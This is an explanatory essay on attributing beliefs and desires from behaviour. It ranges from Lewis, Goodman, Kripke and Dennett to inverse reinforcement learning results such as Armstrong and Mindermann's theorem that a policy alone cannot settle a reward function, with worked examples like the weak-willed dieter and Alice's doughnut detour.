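Lewis's word "unintelligible" could mean that the desire is impossible, that we couldn't understand it, or only that it is very unlikely. Suppose a man keeps a saucer of mud by his bed and refills it when it dries out. His grandmother told him that mud keeps illness away. We could say that he believes her and wants to stay well, or that he wants the mud for its own sake. If everything he does and would do fits both explanations, then on Lewis's theory he doesn't want the mud for its own sake, and the unreasonableness of that desire is part of what makes it false that he has it. "Unlikely" is therefore too weak a word, because unlikely things are sometimes true.

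Now suppose the man's doctor convinces him that mud does nothing for his health, and he goes on refilling the saucer, in private and at some trouble. The explanation about illness no longer fits as well. Perhaps the saucer reminds him of his grandmother. But if no such explanation fits, the desire for mud is the best candidate left. Lewis's limits do not rule that desire out, because they are only presumptions, and Elliott thinks they mainly serve to break ties. The desire is still unintelligible in the ordinary sense, because we could be sure the man had it and have no idea what he saw in mud. Anscombe might reply that he has a compulsion rather than a desire. That seems right if he gets nothing out of the mud and would be glad to be rid of the habit.

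### People who differ from their kind

Elliott argues that Lewis did not hold a view many philosophers attribute to him, that people's beliefs and desires are whichever ones would make them as rational as possible. According to common sense, people are roughly rational, and Lewis warned against attributions that make them more rational than they are. He also thought that beliefs and desires were real inner states that cause behaviour, not just a way of summarising it.

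Elliott also rejects the idea that an interpreter could test an attribution against evidence and behaviour separately and then balance the results. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run if he did. This fact concerns how he would behave if he had different evidence, so an interpreter who separately checks the evidence he has received and how he has behaved will miss it.

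Lewis encouraged some of these misreadings in his paper about Karl by asking what Karl believes and wants given the facts about Karl alone. In *Philosophical Papers, Volume I* (1983), he called this too individualistic and said we should ask what an inner state typically does in members of Karl's kind. One of his examples is a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. If a fault in one calculator stopped this state from having its usual causes and effects, we would still say that the calculator has the number in its register when it is in that state. Similarly, Karl may want fame although nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that counts as a desire for fame in people generally.

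So the theory allows for odd individuals, as long as they are exceptions. Lewis accepted that it may be unclear which group of people counts as Karl's kind, and that Karl's desires may then be indeterminate.

This helps less with the saucer of mud than with fame. Plenty of people want fame, so we can see what the desire typically does. If nobody else wants mud for its own sake, there is no typical case to compare with. We might still identify the man's desire if desires have reusable parts. For example, one part of his state might be what makes other people want things for their own sake, and another might be what they use to think about mud. Lewis found it plausible that the brain contains representations corresponding to our attitudes, but didn't think this was part of the common-sense theory.

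### Believing in a bubble

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, describes a strange attribution that fits everything an ordinary person does. Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and thinks this will help. We could instead say that Karl is almost certain that the world is normal only inside a bubble a few hundred miles across, with nothing outside it. He wants to be rich if the world is like that, but doesn't care whether he is rich or poor if the world is normal everywhere.

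Both explanations fit because the bubble contains everything that affects Karl's senses and everything he directly does. They differ only over possibilities that his evidence and actions can't separate, as with the earlier attributions about the future of Karl's town. If nothing ruled out the bubble, there would be no fact about whether Karl ever thinks about distant stars or only about a world that looks from here as if it had stars.

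Logical consistency doesn't rule out the bubble, because Karl's strange beliefs are consistent. The Rationalization Principle doesn't either, because he has a good reason to hit the seesaw. Davidson's charity seems to rule it out, since we think there is a world outside the bubble. Grandy's principle seems to as well, because we wouldn't believe in the bubble if we were in Karl's place.

But these principles require Karl to resemble us, and an interpreter could attribute the same strange beliefs to us. If everyone believes in a bubble, Karl agrees with everyone else. He also reasons from his evidence as we do from ours and has the same basic values, so the attribution satisfies even Lewis's original version of Charity, which requires nothing more. Similarity to us can rule out belief in the bubble only if something else has already determined what we believe.

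Lewis's later limits don't depend on this comparison. It would be unreasonable for a person to be far more confident, before seeing any evidence, that the world ends a few hundred miles away than that it continues. It would also be unreasonable to care about being rich only if nothing existed beyond the horizon. The limit on artificial contents is less useful here, because "there is nothing more than three hundred miles away" is a fairly simple belief.

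One of Williams's variations is harder to exclude. We could say that Karl has no attitudes to possibilities that differ only outside the bubble. This doesn't give him an unreasonable opinion, so a limit on unreasonable opinions won't rule it out. To rule it out, we also need to say that someone who has looked at the night sky and heard about other countries would normally have some view about what is out there. Williams favours a solution along Lewis's lines but thinks it is harder to work out than most people have realised.

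### Pleasure and pain

In the theory Williams later developed from Lewis's approach, an attribution makes an agent rational partly by making her desires reasonable, so it counts against an attribution if it has her wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake. In a paper on comparing the strengths of different people's desires, Williams describes a case in which the theory seems to give the wrong answer.

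Suppose Bob is gloomy. He hates running, but he hates most other things even more. His near-double is cheerful, loves running and loves most other things slightly less. Bob's utility is −2 for running and −5 for watching television, while his double's is 8 for running and 5 for television. Each prefers running by 3, and all their other utilities also differ by 10 points, so they make the same choices. Their senses have also given them the same evidence. Bob's double plainly wants to go running more than Bob does, but if we choose the most reasonable desires that fit their choices and evidence, we will attribute the same desires to both men.

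Williams solves this by adding pleasure and displeasure to the facts that an attribution has to fit. When Bob thinks about the fact that he is running, he feels bad, while his double feels good. Williams proposes that people ought to take pleasure in believing that something is so only if they want it for its own sake, and want it as strongly as they enjoy believing it. The same goes for displeasure and aversion. Someone who breaks this rule is structurally irrational, because her feelings and desires don't fit together. Williams gives structural rationality priority over the reasonableness of particular desires, so we should attribute stronger desires to Bob's double, even if the things he wants don't merit desires that strong.

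Pleasure plays a smaller part here than in Fehige's theory, which defines desire in terms of it. Williams took the idea of using pleasure from Pautz, but disagrees with Pautz's suggestion that enjoying something gives a person a reason to want it. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering has no reason to want them to suffer, and should try to stop enjoying it. Someone who finds honest criticism of her work unpleasant may be right to keep wanting it.

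If the man with the saucer of mud is delighted whenever he sees it, we have some reason to say that he wants it for its own sake, and on Williams's theory his delight may outweigh the unreasonableness of the desire. He could also answer Anscombe by saying that he enjoys having the mud, but then he wants it for a reason. If he feels nothing, we are more tempted to call his behaviour a compulsion.

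Feelings can also mislead an interpreter. In another of Williams's examples, Sally spends much of her life campaigning against climate change and does nothing about people who push into queues. But queue-jumpers make her angry, and climate change doesn't upset her many times more. Williams says this is a kind of irrationality, because her feelings are out of proportion to her desires. We can agree because we know about her campaigning. If she had been too discouraged to campaign, we might have concluded that she didn't much care about the climate.

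## Separating desires from errors in pursuing them

People's actions, like Sally's anger, can be a poor guide to what they want. A man may look at his phone in bed every night and sincerely want to stop. An interpreter who assumes that he always does what he most wants will conclude that he is happy with the habit. Lewis allowed for some lapses by Karl, but he didn't explain how to tell an error from an unusual desire.

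Computer scientists meet this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Most of their methods assume that the agent chooses the best available option, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an interpreter could learn without assuming anything about how rational the agent is.

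### Policies, planners and rewards

In their framework, an agent's policy is what it does in every state, or situation, it could be in. A reward function gives each act in each state a number from −1 to 1, and plays the part that utility has played so far. The planner is whatever process, rational or biased, turns the reward function into the policy. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then:

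p(R) = π

The framework does not represent beliefs separately, so it treats false beliefs as features of the planner, along with forgetfulness and lack of foresight. The gardener who thinks that carrying an umbrella causes rain has an ordinary desire for rain and a strange planner.

The interpreter sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she knows all of it, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help her. She has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce this policy. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, so the policy alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

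The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π from every reward function. Then it produces π from R.

Another part of the theorem is true by definition. If a planner can produce a policy, then some reward function leads the planner to that policy. So the policy rules out only planners that could never produce it. Lewis's rearrangements of Karl's desires had to keep certain averages fixed because Karl was assumed to be rational. Without that assumption, the interpreter can attribute any desires she likes.

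### A dieter at home and at parties

Suppose a woman on a diet eats cake at parties and refuses it at home. This example has two states and two possible acts in each, so we can write out several combinations of a planner and a reward function that produce her policy.

| Reading | Reward for eating at a party | Reward for refusing at a party | Reward for eating at home | Reward for refusing at home | Planner |
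|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed dieter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the best option at home, always eats at parties |
| Reversed dieter | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the worst option at home, always eats at parties |
| Perfect pursuer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Always takes the best option |
| Perfect avoider | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Always takes the worst option |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does the same things whatever the rewards |

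Most people would probably choose the weak-willed dieter. The reversed dieter wants to eat cake everywhere, but at home she reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call readings like the last three degenerate, because the same constructions work for any policy. To get a perfect pursuer, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. To get a perfect avoider, we reverse both the rewards and the planner. The agent who wants nothing has the planner from the proof.

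Reading the person as a perfect pursuer of her desires is plausible in this small example, since plenty of people like cake at parties and don't want it alone at home. The reading becomes absurd when we extend it to everything she does, because it implies that she also wanted to forget her keys, misread the timetable and knock over her glass.

Economics has a similar version of the perfect pursuer. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we can fit anyone's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each act to the logarithm of how often she chooses it. If the woman eats cake at 80 per cent of parties, the reward is −0.22 for eating and −1.61 for refusing. These numbers generally differ from her true rewards because they count an act's future consequences as part of its immediate appeal. Suppose she refuses cake at home only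 because it makes her ill the next day. From the fitted rewards, we would wrongly infer that she dislikes the cake itself and predict that she would refuse a recipe that didn't make her ill.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can determine an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching her in two environments where her acts have sufficiently different consequences. The method works only if we assume that she is rational apart from noise, because an agent whose way of planning is unknown could respond to the second environment in any way.

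### The cost of a wrong guess

How best to help the dieter depends on which reading of her is correct. Suppose a friend is deciding whether to take a cake to her house. Having it there may be worth 1 to her and not having it −1, or the other way round. If he guesses wrong, she ends up 2 points worse off than she could have been. If he tosses a coin, the expected shortfall is 1 whichever is true. No other method guarantees a smaller one, because the expected shortfalls in the two cases always add up to 2.

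The general name for this shortfall is regret: the reward an agent would have got from the best policy, minus what it gets from the policy actually followed. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which says that, for any policy π a helper might follow:

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, and the one on the right is over all R and all policies π′. So whatever a helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. This limits what a helper can guarantee, but that reward function need not be likely, and a helper with some reason to dismiss it can do better.

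Armstrong and Mindermann also define overriding a person's preferences as putting her in a situation where her actions lead to high regret. A host who presses cake on the dieter overrides her preferences if she is weak-willed, but not if she pursues her desires perfectly. They acknowledge that the definition goes too far. It also counts anyone who leaves her less than perfectly rational as overriding her preferences, and a helper could reduce her regret by taking control of her.

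### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right reading

Scientists also face countless hypotheses that fit all their data, and they prefer simple ones. An interpreter might hope that it is simpler to say the dieter has a few desires and a few weaknesses than to say she wanted every mistake she made.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure something's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A short program can output a chessboard pattern with a million squares, but the results of a million coin tosses usually require a program about as long as a list of the results.

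Suppose the shortest description of everything the dieter would do is 1,000,000 bits long, and simple instructions such as "apply this planner to these rewards" take at most 100 bits. Then no planner and reward function that fit her policy can be described together in fewer than 999,900 bits. If they could, we could add the instruction and describe her policy in fewer than 1,000,000 bits.

We can also build each degenerate reading from the policy with a short instruction. For the perfect pursuer, the instruction is "reward whatever the policy does, and choose the act with the highest reward". If this instruction also takes at most 100 bits, the perfect pursuer has a description of at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the shortest possible. The same bound holds for the perfect avoider and the agent who wants nothing.

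Reversing a reading is just as cheap. Define the reverse of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with any rewards what p would do with the opposite rewards. Reversing both the planner and the rewards then changes nothing about the policy:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The extra instruction is only "reverse both". So whatever the description length of the weak-willed dieter, the reversed dieter's is almost the same.

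These results depend on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed length to any description, but that length can be enormous. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the weak-willed dieter and every other reading takes billions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions above are short, and admit that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. This concession is small, because an interpreter who designed a language to favour her preferred reading would already have decided what the dieter wants.

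Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the reading on which the agent wants nothing is still simple, since its planner never has to compute any rewards. If we count only the complexity of the rewards, that reading is the simplest of all. If we count only the planner, the reading on which the agent pursues her desires perfectly is very simple, because its planner just chooses the highest reward. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would still let us use one degenerate reading for half of the dieter's situations and another for the rest.

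### How far the argument reaches

So far, the argument establishes only that degenerate readings are close to the simplest. To conclude that simplicity favours them, Armstrong and Mindermann also need reasonable readings to be considerably longer. They call this a conjecture and offer three arguments for it:

- A reasonable reading must specify exactly how biased a person is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.
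- Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person when someone argues with her. Any particular reading therefore seems to contain choices that the policy doesn't settle.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to desires for a very long time, and haven't found one.

These arguments make it plausible that a reasonable reading is very long. But the shortest description of the policy is very long too, since it has to cover what a person would do in any situation. The best way to compress it might be to describe what she wants and how she goes wrong. In that case the perfect pursuer's rewards, which we defined by her policy, would have to include her real desires and weaknesses, and the perfect-pursuer reading would be slightly longer than the reasonable one. Even a slight difference could matter, because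 on the usual rule each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability. A hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter starts out about a million times as probable.

A defender of the conjecture can answer that a reasonable reading also specifies how large the person's errors are, which the policy doesn't. The reading must therefore take longer to describe than the policy, unless a short program could calculate her errors from her policy. Nobody has found such a program, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has found the shortest description of a person's policy either.

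If the argument about degenerate readings were enough by itself, it would also threaten physics. We can describe the history of the universe by its starting state and the laws of nature, or we can put the whole history into the starting state and have laws that do nothing. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. But while a physicist who only wants to predict events can use whichever description is shortest, an interpreter also needs to know which part of the description represents the desires. The shortest description of what a brain does might have no such part.

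The argument from reversal is the stronger of the two, and it doesn't need the conjecture. The weak-willed dieter and the reversed dieter are reverses of each other. Which has the shorter description could depend on whether the language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which is irrelevant to what the dieter wants. We can reject the perfect avoider because of what desire is, without appealing to simplicity. If wanting something means being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about, an agent who always does what she "wants" least wants the opposite. This doesn't rule out the reversed dieter so easily, since people do sometimes act against their desires.

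So Armstrong and Mindermann have a good case against relying on simplicity alone to separate desires from errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe the result only as a problem for a learner that looks for the simplest combination of planner and rewards. An interpreter who has already ruled out the reversed and degenerate readings on other grounds can still use simplicity to choose among the rest.

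Armstrong and Mindermann call these other grounds normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no amount of observation can supply them. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions. Lewis's principles would count, since the Rationalization Principle limits the planner and charity limits the desires. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such assumptions to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is loose, because what the dieter wants is a fact about her even if her behaviour doesn't settle it.

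### Assumptions about error

The commonest assumption is that people are noisily rational. The probability that someone takes an option rises exponentially with its utility, so she usually chooses well and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Her mistakes then become evidence. Suppose a woman watches thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent. With the noise level set at 1, the gap in utility between two kinds of film is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies:

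Thrillers over comedies: log(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69

Comedies over documentaries: log(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.10

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares this assumption with a weaker one, for people who are still finding out what they like. The weaker assumption is that the viewer improves in some unknown way, with her average regret per film approaching zero. An interpreter can then do well at identifying her favourite by guessing that it is whatever she chose last, but no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her utilities. If she ends up watching nothing but thrillers, we never find out how she ranks comedies and documentaries. If she is instead noisily rational about what she has learned so far, and her estimates approach the truth, she keeps making mistakes in a predictable pattern. An interpreter who knows how noisy she is can then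 work out all the gaps between her utilities from how often she makes each choice.

Interpreters can also assume they know some of a person's desires. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. With some further restrictions, the researchers could then infer what each server believed about the effect of serving in different directions. Other economists assume they know a person's reward for one act in every state and calculate the other rewards from it. If they are wrong about that act, the other rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits her behaviour perfectly.

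Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mildly mistaken assumptions about how behaviour depends on desires can lead to very large mistakes about the desires. The assumption of noisy rationality is certainly false of people, whose errors are often systematic. Under that assumption, the dieter's regular cake-eating at parties would be good evidence that she wants cake there.

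One response is to learn the pattern of errors from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into serious practical difficulties. Another is to build known human biases into the model. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that the error in the inferred rewards then falls as the model becomes more accurate.

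### Temptation and false belief

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model that jointly infers preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting is a well-known bias in which the value of an outcome falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. It can make someone prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

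Their main example is Alice, who is walking through a small town to find lunch. She passes up the nearest doughnut shop and heads for a vegetarian café, but her route takes her past another doughnut shop, and she goes in. To see how discounting explains this, suppose that doughnuts give her 10 points of utility when she arrives and take away 8 one step later, while the café gives her 9 points one step after she arrives. She divides each amount by 1 plus the number of steps until she gains or loses it.

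| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut shop on her route | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, four steps from the shop and five from the café | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 | 9/7 = 1.29 |
| Three steps later | 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 | 9/4 = 2.25 |

The nearest doughnut shop, three steps from the start, is worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 to her, so she sets off for the café. Just before she reaches the other shop, she changes her mind. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee this. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar preferences, predicts that she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route is seven steps long, the café is still worth 9/9 = 1 to her, which is more than the 0.9 for the nearest doughnut shop.

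An interpreter who knew everything about Alice except how much she liked the café could now infer that its utility to her is between 6.3 and about 9.3. If it were lower, she would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the other one. She therefore values lunch at the café far more than doughnuts, which are worth only 2 points to her without discounting.

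Evans and colleagues' program compares many possible agents, which differ in their utilities, their initial beliefs, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive about the bias, sophisticated about it or free of it. It gives each agent a probability that depends on how likely that agent would be to take the observed route. When the program also allows false beliefs, another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed.

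In another example, an agent chooses doughnuts on two occasions and takes Beth's detour to the café on a third. A model that leaves out the bias infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

They then compared the model's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated several explanations, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another experiment, 31 people saw Alice's route and 40 saw Beth's, with no background information, and wrote explanations in their own words. Few of these fell outside the kinds the model could represent. The people and the model agreed on the top three kinds of explanation for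 each route, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

Finally, 50 people saw the three trips with two visits to the doughnut shop, and 54 per cent of them thought the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59, but the closeness of the numbers means little, because one is a share of people and the other is a degree of confidence. With a margin of 7 points, the 54 per cent could also easily be an even split. The result is still useful, because hardly anybody would have said the café if people simply assumed that the agent preferred whatever it chose most often.

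These experiments test whether the model's assumptions about error match people's, but not whether those assumptions are true, because Alice is only a line on a map and there is no fact about what she wants. A less obvious assumption is that an agent doesn't tend to choose what is worse for her. The model's number for how reliably she chooses what is better runs from 0 for random choice up to infinity for perfect choice. If Evans and colleagues had allowed negative numbers, every set of utilities would have fitted the routes exactly as well as the same set with its signs reversed.

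### Pedestrians with known beliefs

To compare attributions with the truth, researchers need agents whose beliefs and desires they already know. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated pedestrians. Each has fixed preferences among 24 destinations in six categories, such as getting food and attending class, and beliefs about which destinations are open. All of them are open, so a pedestrian's only false beliefs are that some are closed. On each trip, the pedestrian picks a category according to its preferences and a destination in that category that it believes is open, then takes roughly the shortest route.

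The researchers trained a neural network on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, labelled with the pedestrians' actual beliefs, desires and destinations. After training, the network received only movements: ten of a pedestrian's trips as a guide to its habits, five recent trips, and part of the current route. A change of habit is a clue to a false belief, since a pedestrian that has stopped visiting a favourite café may think the café has closed.

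Halfway through a trip, the network picked the right destination 36 per cent of the time, for new pedestrians as well as familiar ones. A random guess would be right about 4 per cent of the time. The network's estimates of desires were also fairly close to the true preferences, but it was much worse at inferring beliefs. It got about 76 per cent of them right, while answering "open" every time would be right at least 79 per cent of the time, since no pedestrian thinks more than five of the 24 destinations are closed. A fairer score combines the share of false beliefs the network finds with the share of its reported false beliefs that are real. The network scored 33 per cent on this measure, compared with zero for always answering "open".

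Doering and colleagues also changed the network's estimates to see how its predictions responded. When they replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with a desire for one category, the predicted probability of that category rose by about 0.34 on average. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about 0.02. When they removed the part of the network that estimates beliefs, it still predicted destinations almost as well. Its accurate predictions of destinations were therefore little evidence that it had estimated the pedestrians' beliefs correctly.

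The researchers could discover this only because they had the true answers. They don't claim that behaviour alone would reveal the pedestrians' beliefs and desires, and they assume from the start that the pedestrians walk sensibly towards their goals. For real people, they suggest looking for indirect signs of belief. If someone changes her route only after a public announcement that a station has closed, she probably didn't know before. They think desires will be easier to infer, because the places a person has visited reveal her preferences. That inference would be wrong about Alice, who went to the doughnut shop even though she preferred the café.

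## Testing attributions by prediction

Doering and colleagues could check their network's estimates because they had assigned the pedestrians' beliefs and desires themselves. With a real person, the closest check is to see what she does next. An interpreter who thinks Nora wants tea rather than coffee expects her to make tea tomorrow, and if she starts making coffee every day, the interpreter was probably wrong. But all the evidence for the attribution comes from past mornings, and it isn't obvious why we should be able to learn anything from them about a new one.

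### Tea until New Year

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that past cases support a prediction only under some descriptions of them. Every emerald that anyone has examined was green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. If we extend the grue pattern, we should expect an emerald first examined after that date to be blue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue are both logically consistent and fit every observation so far.

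We can define a desire in the same way. Let "teoffee" mean tea until the end of this year and coffee from then on. Nora has made tea every morning for ten years. "Nora wants tea" and "Nora wants teoffee" both fit all of those choices. On either attribution, her preferences are transitive and she always takes her best option. The attributions differ only in what they predict from January on, when the first predicts that she will keep making tea and the second that she will switch to coffee.

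Waiting until January wouldn't help, because by then we could define another word with a later date. Lewis's interpreter doesn't have this problem, because he already knows what Karl would do in every situation. It affects all real interpreters, since they have seen only some of what a person does.

We can't rule out a desire for teoffee just by assuming that people's tastes stay the same unless something changes them, because what counts as a change depends on the terms we use to describe tastes. Let "teoffee" mean tea until the end of this year and coffee from then on, and let "coftea" mean coffee until the end of this year and tea from then on. Someone who thought in these terms would say that an ordinary tea drinker wants teoffee now and will switch to coftea in January. If she assumed that tastes don't change, she would predict that the tea drinker will still want teoffee in January,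 and so will want coffee.

Banning descriptions that mention dates wouldn't help either, because some of them are accurate. Many people give up alcohol every January, and a shopkeeper who ignores this will order too much wine.

### Plus and quus

Asking Nora what she wants doesn't remove the need to wait. Suppose she says that she wants tea. We know what she means by "tea" only from how she has used the word, and all those uses came before January, so they fit teoffee equally well.

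Saul Kripke raised this problem about meaning in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his example, which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells, a person has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

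x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her earlier sums fit both addition and quus, but if she meant quus, she should now answer 5. She can't reply that she had told herself to answer 125 here, because she had never thought about this sum. She can say that she meant to keep applying the same function. But Kripke asks "who is to say what function this was?" (quoted in Sider, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*), since she had given herself only a finite number of examples.

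Kripke's sceptic goes further than Goodman, because he denies that any fact about a person makes it true that she meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the challenge as covering the contents of thoughts as well as the meanings of words. If the sceptic is right, no fact determines whether Nora wants tea or teoffee, and what she chooses in January won't settle it.

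Kripke argued that a person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't establish that she meant plus, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who often forgets to carry the one has dispositions that fit some odd function, but we don't think she means that function by "+". To call her answers mistakes, we must already have decided that she means plus. Similarly, an interpreter must already have decided what the dieter wants before calling any of her choices errors.

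The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein describes when we are entitled to attribute a meaning, and gives up looking for a fact that determines what a speaker means. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that a woman means green by "green" if she uses the word as we do. The same test would catch anyone who answered 5 to 68 + 57, since the rest of us answer 125. It helps less with a sum that nobody has ever done, because the community's past answers also fit more than one function.

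### Which descriptions to extend

A prediction therefore depends on a regularity in what someone has done and on a prior restriction on which descriptions of that regularity we may extend to new cases. Goodman called such descriptions "projectible". "Wants tea" is projectible and "wants teoffee" presumably isn't, but Nora's choices can't account for the difference, since they fit both.

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so when the two lead to different predictions, we should prefer the one that uses "green". Similarly, people have always predicted what others will eat and drink from what those others like, but never from a liking for teoffee.

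Entrenchment seems to describe accurately which descriptions we trust, but it doesn't explain why we are right to trust them. If our ancestors had talked about teoffee, their predictions would have come true as often as ours have, and entrenchment would now favour the prediction of coffee in January. Entrenchment also counts against new ideas. When psychologists first explained people's choices by hyperbolic discounting, the description had no record. Goodman allowed a new term to gain entrenchment from related ones, but then we need to know which terms are related.

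With desires we can do a little better than with emeralds. Nora presumably likes tea for its taste and warmth, which will be the same in January. People who give up alcohol after New Year have a known reason that involves the date, but nobody has suggested why teoffee would appeal to Nora, so Lewis's limits on eligible desires count against attributing a desire for it to her. This reasoning doesn't solve Goodman's problem, because it still extends other descriptions, such as the taste of tea, into the future. But it ties the prediction about Nora to many others that we already rely on.

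### The intentional stance

Dennett gave prediction a larger role, as part of what makes an attribution true. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial. The intentional stance has four steps:

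1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what serves its goals if its beliefs are true.

By default, we attribute to a person every truth that matters to her interests and that her experience has made available to her, along with basic desires such as food, comfort and freedom from pain. We attribute false beliefs and harmful desires only with a special explanation of how she came to have them. These defaults restrict which descriptions we extend, and they exclude teoffee until someone can give such an explanation.

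In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone and says, "You're coming home early? Within the hour? And bringing the boss to dinner?" She asks the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian who makes the same prediction from physics alone. The Martian has to calculate the path of every vehicle on the route, including one the car narrowly avoids hitting, and can't understand how the listener did it with so little information.

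The Martian can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but it misses that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. We need the broker's beliefs and desires to say what those movements have in common.

### Patterns that beat a list

The Martian misses a pattern. According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list of the data, even if nobody ever finds that description. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a grid of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots mostly alternate between ten black and ten white, it is shorter to state that rule and list the exceptions.

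Suppose that over a year Nora makes tea on 350 mornings and coffee on 15. Listing her choice for every morning takes 365 bits. Nine bits can identify any day of the year, so listing the 15 exceptions takes 135 bits. The description "tea, except on these days" is therefore shorter than the full list if the rule itself takes fewer than 230 bits. If she had tossed a coin each morning, there would be about 180 exceptions, and listing them this way would take over 1,600 bits. If we don't care which days are the exceptions, we can also say that she makes tea 96 per cent of the time.

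Compression doesn't rule out teoffee because, as with the reversed dieter, a rule's length depends on the language. In English, the teoffee rule is longer than the ordinary one only by a date, and in a language with words for teoffee and coftea it would be shorter. So an attribution must also predict new cases well. Dennett points out that people who use ordinary beliefs and desires to bet on what others will do win far more often than they would by chance, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology.

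### Thermostats and lecterns

A common objection is that this test attributes beliefs to things that obviously have none. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room at a certain temperature and will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. We can even predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there.

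Dennett rejects the lectern as a believer because we already knew it would stay put and invented a belief and a desire to match. He accepts the thermostat as an extreme case. Its states have very little content, since the same device could control the water level in a tank if we attached it to different equipment. Suppose we give it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. The more we add, the fewer other jobs it could do, and the more definite its beliefs become. Dennett thinks there is no "magic moment" at which it starts to have real beliefs.

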